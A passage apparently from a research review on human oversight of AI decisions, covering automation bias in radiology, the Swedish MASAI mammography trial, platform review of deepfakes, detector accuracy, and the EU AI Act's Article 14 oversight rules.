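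The results also improved over time, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI, notes that the overall loss disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are included. A newer synthesis suggests that the improvement did not last. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

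Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* included the AI alone, so the finding of a loss rests on a small part of the evidence. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI system rechecked 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the extracted data, but the researchers call for larger independent checks.

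In the 2024 analysis, the average loss was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain it, even though most participants were probably lay people. The published table lists 235 comparisons for experts and 135 for non-experts, but it probably swaps these counts, because paid online workers alone provided 164 of the 370 comparisons.

Lack of practice is a more promising explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback, and their results averaged 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback, though the difference could be due to chance.

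The contrast was larger when the AI explained its output, with a loss of 0.31 when people received no feedback and a gain of about 0.3 when they did. Feedback may let people learn which explanations to trust. But only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback, and no experiment tested the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

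### Radiologists who see an AI's estimate

Radiology is the best-studied parallel to synthetic media detection, because a radiologist also judges an image, sometimes after seeing a program's estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The study treated the averaged opinions of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answers.

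The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their average performance, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

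Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes, using a model of how people update their beliefs:

log-odds after advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal judge gives the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d) a weight of 1 each, and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so b was smaller than d. That mistake alone would have made the advice less useful but not harmful. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

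Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on an X-ray leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 40%. If the AI has detected only that shadow, the radiologist should stay at 40%. Treating the two estimates as independent evidence would raise the figure to 80%, and giving the AI's estimate half the weight of independent evidence would still raise it to 62%. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a video if the reviewer and the detector had both reacted to the same blurred edge around a face.

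A statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' estimates ranked a random case with the disease above a random case without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. The radiologists did not combine the estimates well themselves, so Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who has not seen its estimate. Some of the same researchers found that dividing cases between the AI and people worked best in their fact-checking experiment.

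### Wrong suggestions and the value of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggested ratings supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the two before it.

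| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong | Right on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as the supposed AI. Every group relied too much on wrong suggestions, but they also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones.

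The drop from 79.7% to 19.8% does not show how many correct ratings the wrong suggestions made incorrect, because nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion. The radiologists might have got some of those 12 wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers reported no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups were tiny, but the pattern matches the mammogram results.

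Skilled readers can still lose more than weak ones overall, because they have more correct answers to give up. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite a study in which Povyakalo and others examined older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the hit rate of the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six best by 14.5 points.

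Whether people are doing their usual kind of work may matter more than their experience in the field. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used either online workers judging matters they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts doing tasks outside their jobs. The evidence of automation bias was much weaker when experts did work like their own, as they did in all four studies that found none.

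Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no reason to care about a task accept advice because it saves effort. That may be part of the explanation, but many of the studies that found automation bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to check than a diagnosis. And the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment followed wrong suggestions while doing something close to their normal work.

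People may follow bad advice from other people as readily as bad advice from an AI. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and others in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's verdict may therefore be at risk too, even when nobody mentions the detector.

### How a Swedish trial divided the work

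The most encouraging evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the trial, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

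In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas, so the design combined routing with advised review. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms went to a single reader. That works out at about 110 readings per 100 mammograms, instead of the 200 needed when two radiologists read every one.

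| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The first row comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such trials, the second from HealthDay (2026), and the last two from Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found at that screening or before the next one.

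The improvement in the hit rate comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were diagnosed afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

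The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that AI support can improve on two radiologists, but it does not show synergy. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that AI alone might have done well too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer. By the trial's criteria, neither was worse than standard reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists in that trial made their judgments without seeing the AI's results.

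MASAI assigned a second reader to the mammograms where a second opinion was most likely to matter. A separate study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that the software version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening. If the same held in Sweden, screening found a cancer in about one in 18 of the mammograms with two readers, compared with about one in 1,100 of those with one. But the software gave its top score to only 45% of the cancers diagnosed between screenings, so it was much less useful for finding the ones radiologists tend to miss.

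Other research also favours dividing the work, though the evidence is thin. Only three experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis divided it in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. In one of them, by Hemmer and others, an AI classified the images on which it was predicted to do better than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they were right on 84% of images, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* also links dividing the work to better results, but cautions that other features of those experiments may be responsible.

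### Why people miss rare targets

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. The ID checkers in *You shall not pass* missed more fakes when fakes were rare. A radiologist who screens healthy women finds only five or six cancers per 1,000 mammograms, while many laboratory tests include far more. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) designed a study of how the rarity of cancer affects radiologists, using a set of screening mammograms in which half the women had cancer.

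Signal detection theory explains why a sensible person might behave this way. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a person should require stronger evidence before reporting a rarer target. The table shows the cut-off that minimises mistakes for a judge with a sensitivity of 2.

| Share of items that are targets | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% |
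| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The judge is equally able in each row, but when only 1% of items are targets, the judge would be right 99% of the time while missing nine in ten targets. A test with equal numbers of real and synthetic items can therefore badly overstate how many fakes a reviewer will catch at work.

People don't have to shift their cut-off this far. The pairs of radiologists in the Swedish trial caught 74% of cancers. With their sensitivity of about 2.8, they would have made the fewest mistakes by catching little more than a third. They accepted about 15 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women because missing a cancer is much worse than calling a woman back for more tests. An organisation could likewise tell its reviewers how many false alarms it will accept for each extra fake they catch.

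Sorting items by detector score also helps, because targets are more common among high-scoring items, but it makes them even rarer among the rest. A reviewer who knows that an item scored low may expect to find nothing and look less carefully.

### What carries over to synthetic media

The radiologists in these studies had years of training and were usually not far behind the AI. Reviewers of synthetic media are often much further behind. Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest losses when people were far behind the AI, as someone who can't tell a StyleGAN2 face from a photograph would be. Experienced readers of machine-written text, and people judging new kinds of generated video, are closer to the radiologists' position. A journalist or teacher may be an expert in their own profession but not in spotting synthetic media, so the weaker automation bias among experts may not apply to them.

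A division of labour like the Swedish one requires a detector whose scores rank items well. Forgeries, unlike tumours, can change to avoid detection, because forgers switch to new generators and can test their work against public detectors. Adding a person doesn't reliably help with unfamiliar material. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and others in which people working with AI on three difficult tasks did no better than the AI alone on examples unlike its training data.

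Hospitals can also record many of the cancers that radiologists miss, because these eventually cause symptoms. A fake that nobody recognises may never be discovered, so a platform can count its false alarms after appeals but seldom knows what share of fakes it catches. Without that figure, it can't give reviewers useful feedback or tell whether adding them has helped. Mixing items with known answers into the queue could partly solve this.

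False alarms are also easier to resolve in medical screening. Women called back after screening have further tests, which usually settle the question, but a student accused of using a chatbot rarely has access to such a test. At the Swedish trial's false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse 150 students.

The radiologists' use of clinical history is easier to copy. A reviewer can find out who first posted a video, whether other recordings of the event exist, or whether a caller can be reached on a known number. A reviewer who uses such information, as radiologists use a patient's history, is less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes than one who only re-examines the same image or recording.

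## What is known about human review in practice

Few organisations publish how often their reviewers are right about synthetic media. The EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms report the accuracy and error rate of the "automated means" they use for moderation, but that wording leaves out the people who check the software's decisions. Evidence from newsrooms, universities and banks consists mostly of single cases, many of which became public because something had gone wrong.

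### What platforms report

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports to follow a common EU template, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives some figures that platforms reported for their software. These figures cover all kinds of rule-breaking, not just synthetic media.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Hit rate |
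|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well software detects violations when violations are rare. Facebook's software missed nearly half of them, yet its accuracy rounds to 100%. YouTube's software missed nearly all of them and was still 98.9% accurate.

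Platforms' records don't reliably show which moderation decisions involved a person. Platforms must send an EU database a statement about each restriction they impose. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but classed none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as not automated, although it had acted almost instantly. These labels are therefore not a reliable basis for comparing decisions made with and without a reviewer.

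*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by three Meta employees, reports that the company's software now decides essentially every item within its remit unless the law requires human review. Human reviewers mostly re-examine samples to estimate the software's error rate. They use the same rulebook as the software, so they may make the same mistakes.

One proposal is to use appeals as a check. Each time a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it admits a mistake, so the number of reversals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. In a hypothetical example, a platform removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals, so at least 4.7% were wrong. This minimum holds even if few people appeal, because uncontested mistakes can only raise the total. If the platform had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it would have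 broken that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified. A platform that recorded which removals a person had confirmed could apply the same test to its reviewers. But EU rules don't define accuracy, so a platform may also report the share of decisions that survive appeal, which it could raise by rejecting more appeals.

### Reports that never reached a reviewer

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on individual posts, has described how Meta labels deepfakes. Software adds an "AI Info" label to still images whose files contain a marker from an AI program. Video and audio get this label only if the uploader discloses the use of AI. The stronger "High Risk" labels are for altered media that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter, and only in-house policy staff can apply them. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video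 in Israel-Iran Conflict*, these staff may use outside evidence, such as a fact-check that cites a detector or a forensic expert. However, they see only the few posts that someone escalates to them.

The case concerned a video that a Facebook page posted in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. The video appeared to show widespread destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa and received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it nine times in total, but Meta's software never ranked it high enough for human review. Another program put it in a queue for independent fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never reached it because Meta flags more posts than they can check. Meta's own staff looked at the video only after the Board took up the case, and decided that it was too late for a label to matter.

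The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* describes a Scottish councillor who reported a deepfake of herself making an inflammatory remark about refugees. No human at Meta looked at her report or her later appeal, although she knew better than any detector whether she had said those words. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes a manipulated protest video that about 100,000 people saw. Meta's software flagged it and reduced its reach outside the US, but fact-checkers did not review it because they had too many other posts to check.

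In another case, the Oversight Board found that ordinary moderators lacked the authority to enforce Meta's rule against impersonating a celebrity to defraud people. An advertisement for an online game had used an AI-altered video of the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário. It drew more than 50 reports and 600,000 views, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*. The Board also found that Meta was probably tolerating many scams to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements. Meta's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* lists the Board's request to enforce the rule more widely as "Assessing Feasibility".

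The Board picks which cases to hear, so these four can't be used to estimate how often review fails. They show that a platform can have human review and still leave a widely viewed fake unexamined. Nobody at Meta looked at the Haifa video or the councillor's until the Board asked, so better-trained reviewers would not have helped with either.

In September 2026 the Board asked Meta to prioritize AI content that users report (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). This would have helped the councillor, but user reports are generally a poor way to detect synthetic media. For example, the user who took the Haifa video to the Board complained of "terrorism acts" and gave no clear sign of knowing that the video was made with AI.

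### Newsrooms, universities, identity checks and payments

Journalists who verify footage can use detectors, but they usually also look for the source. The news agency AFP had already identified a nearly identical Haifa video from TikTok as AI-generated. Free detectors are a weak substitute for this work. The Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* describes a 2024 test in which a tool labeled a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama "not a deepfake" after the testers lowered the resolution and cut the end of the clip. Clips often reach a newsroom after several people have shortened and compressed them, so a verdict of "authentic" may result only from lost detail. The German broadcaster DW tested three free tools for detecting synthetic voices and concluded that journalists still lacked a dependable one.

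*Fit for Purpose?* (2025), an evaluation of detectors on political deepfakes from social media, points out that journalists and forensic experts can judge whether a tool suits their material, which ordinary users seldom can. It also acknowledges that its labels for authentic and fake items were partly subjective. A newsroom measuring its error rate would have the same difficulty, because some clips are never confirmed as authentic or fake.

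In a university misconduct case, the instructor typically sees the essay and a detector's score. The instructor can also ask for drafts or have the student explain the argument in person, which the detector cannot do. If the student denies using a chatbot, the instructor may never learn the truth, and so gets little feedback to improve later judgments. ICML's hidden instructions avoided some of this uncertainty.

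Staff who check identity remotely compare a face with the photograph on a document. In the experiment closest to this task, by Ibsen and colleagues, the average participant was right on about 65% of pairs, but the participants were not passport officers. Staff who can retrieve the photograph held by the issuing authority can compare the face with an image the applicant can't easily alter. Even that comparison fails if the applicant originally submitted a blend of two people's faces, because the official photograph then resembles both people.

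In payment fraud, the last check may be an employee without a detector. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) cites a finance officer in Hong Kong who transferred US$25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his chief financial officer and colleagues. He may have taken each familiar face as confirmation of the others, but the same fraudsters controlled them all. Calling one of those colleagues on a known number would have given him separate evidence. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes the research firm Gartner as saying that relying on people to detect synthetic media is "rarely effective". The Hong Kong case fits that view, though a well-chosen question exposed the Ferrari impersonator.

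### A professional investigator against public tools

Rettinger and colleagues also tested how well a professional detects deepfakes without outside evidence. An investigator with law enforcement experience judged 150 still images, 90 of them deepfakes, and could only look at them and zoom in. Three free online classifiers judged the same images.

| Judge | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
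|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 94% | 94% | 7% |
| FaceOnLive | 79% | 70% | 8% |
| Bitmind | 68% | 52% | 8% |
| DecopyAI | 66% | 48% | 7% |

The study also covered FotoForensics, Forensically, and InVID & WeVerify, which produce maps of features such as noise and compression that a person has to interpret. Investigators used them on a different set of 100 images and were right 69% to 78% of the time, with false-alarm rates between 30% and 62%. These results can't be compared directly with the 94%, because the images were different and the results also reflect human judgment. The maps may have misled the investigators, as heat maps seem to have misled Boyd and colleagues' participants. But the second set also included retouched photographs that counted as real, which may have made the images harder to classify.

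The paper refers to "human evaluators", but Rettinger and colleagues specify in a later conference abstract that one investigator judged the 150 images. That person did well, making only nine mistakes, but one person's result is weak evidence about others in the profession. The comparison also depends on which tools were tested. All three classifiers missed all ten images made with HeyGen, a commercial program for generating avatars, and without those ten FaceOnLive would have scored 84%. The best detector in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study was 97% accurate on the faces it suited, so a detector suited to these images might have beaten this investigator.

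The investigator and FaceOnLive disagreed on about 35 images, and the investigator was right on about 29 of them. If the investigator had seen FaceOnLive's verdicts and taken advice at the average rates in *Beyond AI advice*, the investigator's accuracy would have fallen from 94% to about 91%, which is still far better than FaceOnLive alone. It might be better to use FaceOnLive afterwards to choose images for a second look, because the disagreements included about six of the investigator's nine mistakes. Rettinger and colleagues also recommend escalating disagreements.

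Many professionals have little experience with deepfakes. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (MacDermott, 2026) surveyed 59 people working in digital forensics, cybersecurity and related research. Only 22% felt confident they could detect a deepfake, and 71% said their employer had given them no guidance. About 42% had never or almost never encountered manipulated media at work. Most respondents were in the UK, and only 13 worked in law enforcement or government. Low confidence doesn't prove low accuracy, but people who seldom see deepfakes have few chances to learn from them.

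### Readers who accuse authors of using AI

Some Amazon customers judge authorship in their reviews without being asked to. Dibia collected 863 critical reviews of 78 bestselling books in early 2026, and a language model identified 38 that seemed to allege AI authorship, though two of these turned out to make no such claim. Thirteen of the 38 were among the 37 critical reviews of books about generative AI.

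Nobody knows who or what wrote most of these books, so the study can't give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. It can show that some accusations are false, because two reviewers accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. As with successful appeals, these two cases are only a minimum count of false accusations, since the other 34 could all be right or mostly wrong.

The reasons readers gave also differ in value. Of the 36 accusations, seven came with no evidence, eight mainly cited prose style and seven mainly cited shallow content, which a person can also write. Three reviewers questioned whether the author existed, which other people can check, and four pointed to visible traces of AI, such as odd generated pictures.

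Agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks. Eight books drew at least two accusations, but reviewers cited evidence, such as generated images or an author they couldn't trace, for only four of them. Reviews are also public, so one customer may have repeated another's suspicion. A bookseller could reasonably treat several accusations as a reason to investigate, but not as proof. Dibia's sample consists of the critical reviews that Amazon customers found most helpful, so it can't show how many readers had no suspicions.

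### Looking at an item and investigating it

A reviewer who investigates an item, for example by tracing the first upload or asking the person shown, has evidence that the detector lacks. In the confirm-rule example with 10,000 items, a reviewer who only looked at the flagged items kept 54 of the 90 correct flags and 149 of the 495 false ones, which gave a precision of 27%. If the reviewer could instead phone the person shown in each flagged item and get the right answer 99% of the time, they would keep about 89 correct flags and 5 false ones, and precision would be 95%.

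In *The Impact of Contextual Information in Social Media Posts* (Heikkilä, 2026), 73 cybersecurity students judged images with and without the surrounding text of a social media post. Suspicious context made students more accurate on deepfakes but less accurate on authentic images. It apparently made them readier to call any image fake without making them better at telling the difference. Students also felt more confident with context, but greater confidence did not go with greater accuracy.

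Heikkilä created the posts for the experiment, so a suspicious caption could appear with an authentic image. Outside the laboratory, captions and accounts may be better clues. When the Board asked Meta about the page that posted the Haifa video, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts for misrepresenting identity, artificially boosting engagement or being connected to a disabled account. These violations didn't prove the video was synthetic, but they gave Meta a reason to act that didn't depend on anyone noticing details in the video. Context also helped the radiologists who saw patients' clinical histories.

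Investigators can also make the mistake of verifying the event instead of the recording. Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran that forensic analysts later judged probably AI-generated, according to the Oversight Board. The attack had happened, so a reviewer who only confirmed the event would have accepted the video as genuine. Finding the original recording, or the person who filmed it, is stronger evidence than finding that the scene is plausible. Asking the person shown also has limits, because a politician may dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake.

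Platforms could reuse the results of one investigation for many posts. Meta applies fact-checkers' ratings to identical and nearly identical posts, but the Board thinks the text overlaid on the Haifa video may have prevented a match with the version AFP had checked. Broader matching would apply correct ratings to more posts, but it would also spread mistaken ones and could match authentic footage that merely looks similar.

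### How working conditions could change the results

Participants in laboratory studies usually see many fakes in a short session and face no consequences for mistakes. There is little direct evidence about how reviewers of synthetic media perform under other conditions, but related results suggest what to expect.

Fakes are rarer at work than in most experiments, which should lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

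Forgers can adapt to the people and detectors that judge their work, so both should be less accurate in practice than in experiments. Which one loses more accuracy depends on which the forger is trying to deceive. A forger who tests clips on a public detector until one passes reduces the detector's accuracy more than the reviewer's, which makes the reviewer more valuable. A fraudster who wants to deceive one employee will choose the voice or face that people find most convincing.

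Fatigue should make reviewers less able to tell real items from fake ones, although accuracy declined during only one of Casu and colleagues' five tests. Tired reviewers may also accept more of the detector's verdicts without checking them. This would reduce accuracy if the detector is weak, but could increase it if the detector is strong, because rested reviewers overturn so many correct verdicts.

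Quotas should harm investigation more than inspection. Mai and colleagues' listeners did no better when they spent longer on a recording, so a time limit might do little harm if reviewers can only look or listen. Tracing a video or reaching a witness takes much longer. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent the EU database about 630 million statements in six months. Spending one minute on each would have required about 7,100 people working eight hours every day. Platforms can therefore investigate only a small fraction of posts, and the system that selects those posts may matter more than the reviewers' skill.

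Reviewers at work also face worse consequences for one kind of error than for the other. An instructor who fears accusing an honest student is likely to flag fewer essays, which lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. An employee who would be blamed for a fraudulent transfer, but not for a delayed one, is likely to become more suspicious, which raises both rates.

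## Oversight rules that rely on a human as the last check

A rule that makes a person the last check on an AI system assumes that the person can recognise the system's errors. But Berger and colleagues found that people are poor at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The rule also assumes that people will act on the errors they notice, but many people who had correctly called a video of Kim Jong-un fake changed their answer after seeing the detector's wrong answer. Finally, the rule assumes that people won't overturn more correct outputs than wrong ones, but weak reviewers of a strong detector tend to do so.

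Reviewers who can investigate an item are more likely to meet these conditions than reviewers who can only look at it. A law that requires human review across many fields covers both kinds of reviewer.

### What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also let them "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive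 bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

Article 14 covers few of the detectors that platforms, newsrooms, banks and universities use. It applies only to high-risk systems, and Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, does not mention synthetic media detection by name. A deepfake detector falls under the annex if the police use it to judge the reliability of evidence. Software that looks for machine-written answers in an exam probably does too, because the annex includes systems that monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests. It is less clear whether this extends to essays written at home. The annex does not list content moderation or verifying news footage, and its entry on credit scoring excludes software that detects financial fraud.

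A provider can also exempt a listed system by deciding for itself that the system poses no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on software that is only meant to support them. The provision therefore exempts some systems that could cause automation bias from the Act's safeguard against it.

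Article 14 does not yet apply to the uses in Annex III. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duties. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products is August 2028, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. The transparency duties in Article 50, which include disclosing deepfakes, have applied since August 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the postponement delayed these demands without fixing them.

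Article 14 sets a stricter rule for software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is a confirm rule with two reviewers. In the earlier example with 10,000 items, if the reviewers judged independently, adding a second of the same quality would raise the share of correct flags from 27% to 42% but reduce the number of fakes caught from 54 to 32. That may be a good trade where a false match could lead to an arrest, but a poor one where a missed fake could let a thief empty a bank account.

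### Awareness without a remedy

Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias without requiring anyone to reduce it. A provider might try to meet this duty with just a notice in the manual saying people tend to trust software too much. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should demand more, because it also requires oversight to be effective. But the text doesn't specify any measures, and they see a considerable risk that providers will settle for the notice.

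The division of duties between provider and deployer adds to the problem. Psychologists link automation bias to interface design, tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other causes, and Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read Article 26 together with Article 14 and extend the provider's duty to deployers, at least for the causes they control.

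The duty would also be hard to enforce. Nobody can tell from one wrong decision that an overseer was biased, since an instructor who agrees with a false flag might have suspected the essay anyway. Showing bias usually takes many decisions or an experiment, and for some decisions nobody knows the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could, for example, use timestamps to check whether reviewers approved outputs too quickly to have examined them.

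Article 14 also warns against over-reliance on AI advice but doesn't mention under-reliance, which caused about five times as many errors in Berger and colleagues' data. Suppose a warning reduced how often people switched to the AI's answer from 34% to 24% when it was right, and from 20% to 13% when it was wrong. In every 100 cases, the warning would prevent about one error and cause about two. The same warning would help if the AI were wrong in most disagreements, as a detector might be on an unfamiliar kind of fake.

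Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the focus on over-reliance may be deliberate. Lawmakers may prefer a person's mistake to a machine's because a person still makes the decision. But this focus gives providers a reason to design systems that encourage people to reject correct outputs. The resulting errors would harm deployers and anyone else affected by them.

European privacy law also gives organisations a reason to involve a person in decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the automated score had been decisive, even though a person at the lender could formally decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and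 still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

When a detector is much better than its reviewers, they make the most accurate decisions by accepting nearly every verdict, but a court may think nobody reviewed the verdicts. A university could face this problem if its instructors almost always agreed with a detector. Reviewers could make their role more visible by overruling the detector more often, but unless they had new evidence, they would also make more mistakes.

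Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards used to implement the Act refer to current research on automation bias. Testing each oversight arrangement in an experiment would be the most rigorous option, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find that too costly to do for every high-risk system. A checklist of known causes and remedies would be cheaper. Evidence from detection experiments suggests that such a checklist should also cover under-reliance.

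### Review as cover for a flawed system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, so the policies give officials and the public a false sense of security. A government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm because a person will check it, and when the algorithm causes harm, both the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

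The same objection applies to universities that use detectors. A university might refuse to accuse students based solely on software that wrongly flags 10% of honest essays, but accept the software if an instructor reviews each flag. But an instructor with no experience of writing with language models would probably confirm about half of the false flags. The university would then be using a detector it considers too unreliable to use alone, without a reliable check on it. The instructor may also be blamed for false accusations because they make the final decision.

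Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The Swedish breast screening programme came close to meeting the evidence requirement, because a randomised trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists. Few organisations that look for synthetic media have published anything similar.

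Green's argument implies that an organisation should first ask whether the detector is good enough to use, without assuming that the reviewer will make up for its faults. It doesn't imply that removing the reviewer would make a flawed detector safe.

### Reasons for review that accuracy does not measure

Human reviewers can also be useful in ways that accuracy tests don't measure. Berger and colleagues point out that an expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held legally and ethically responsible. A named person who must sign a misconduct finding has to give reasons, and others can question or discipline them. This works only if the reviewer has the time and authority to refuse. Otherwise, as Green warns, the reviewer can be blamed for a decision they didn't control.

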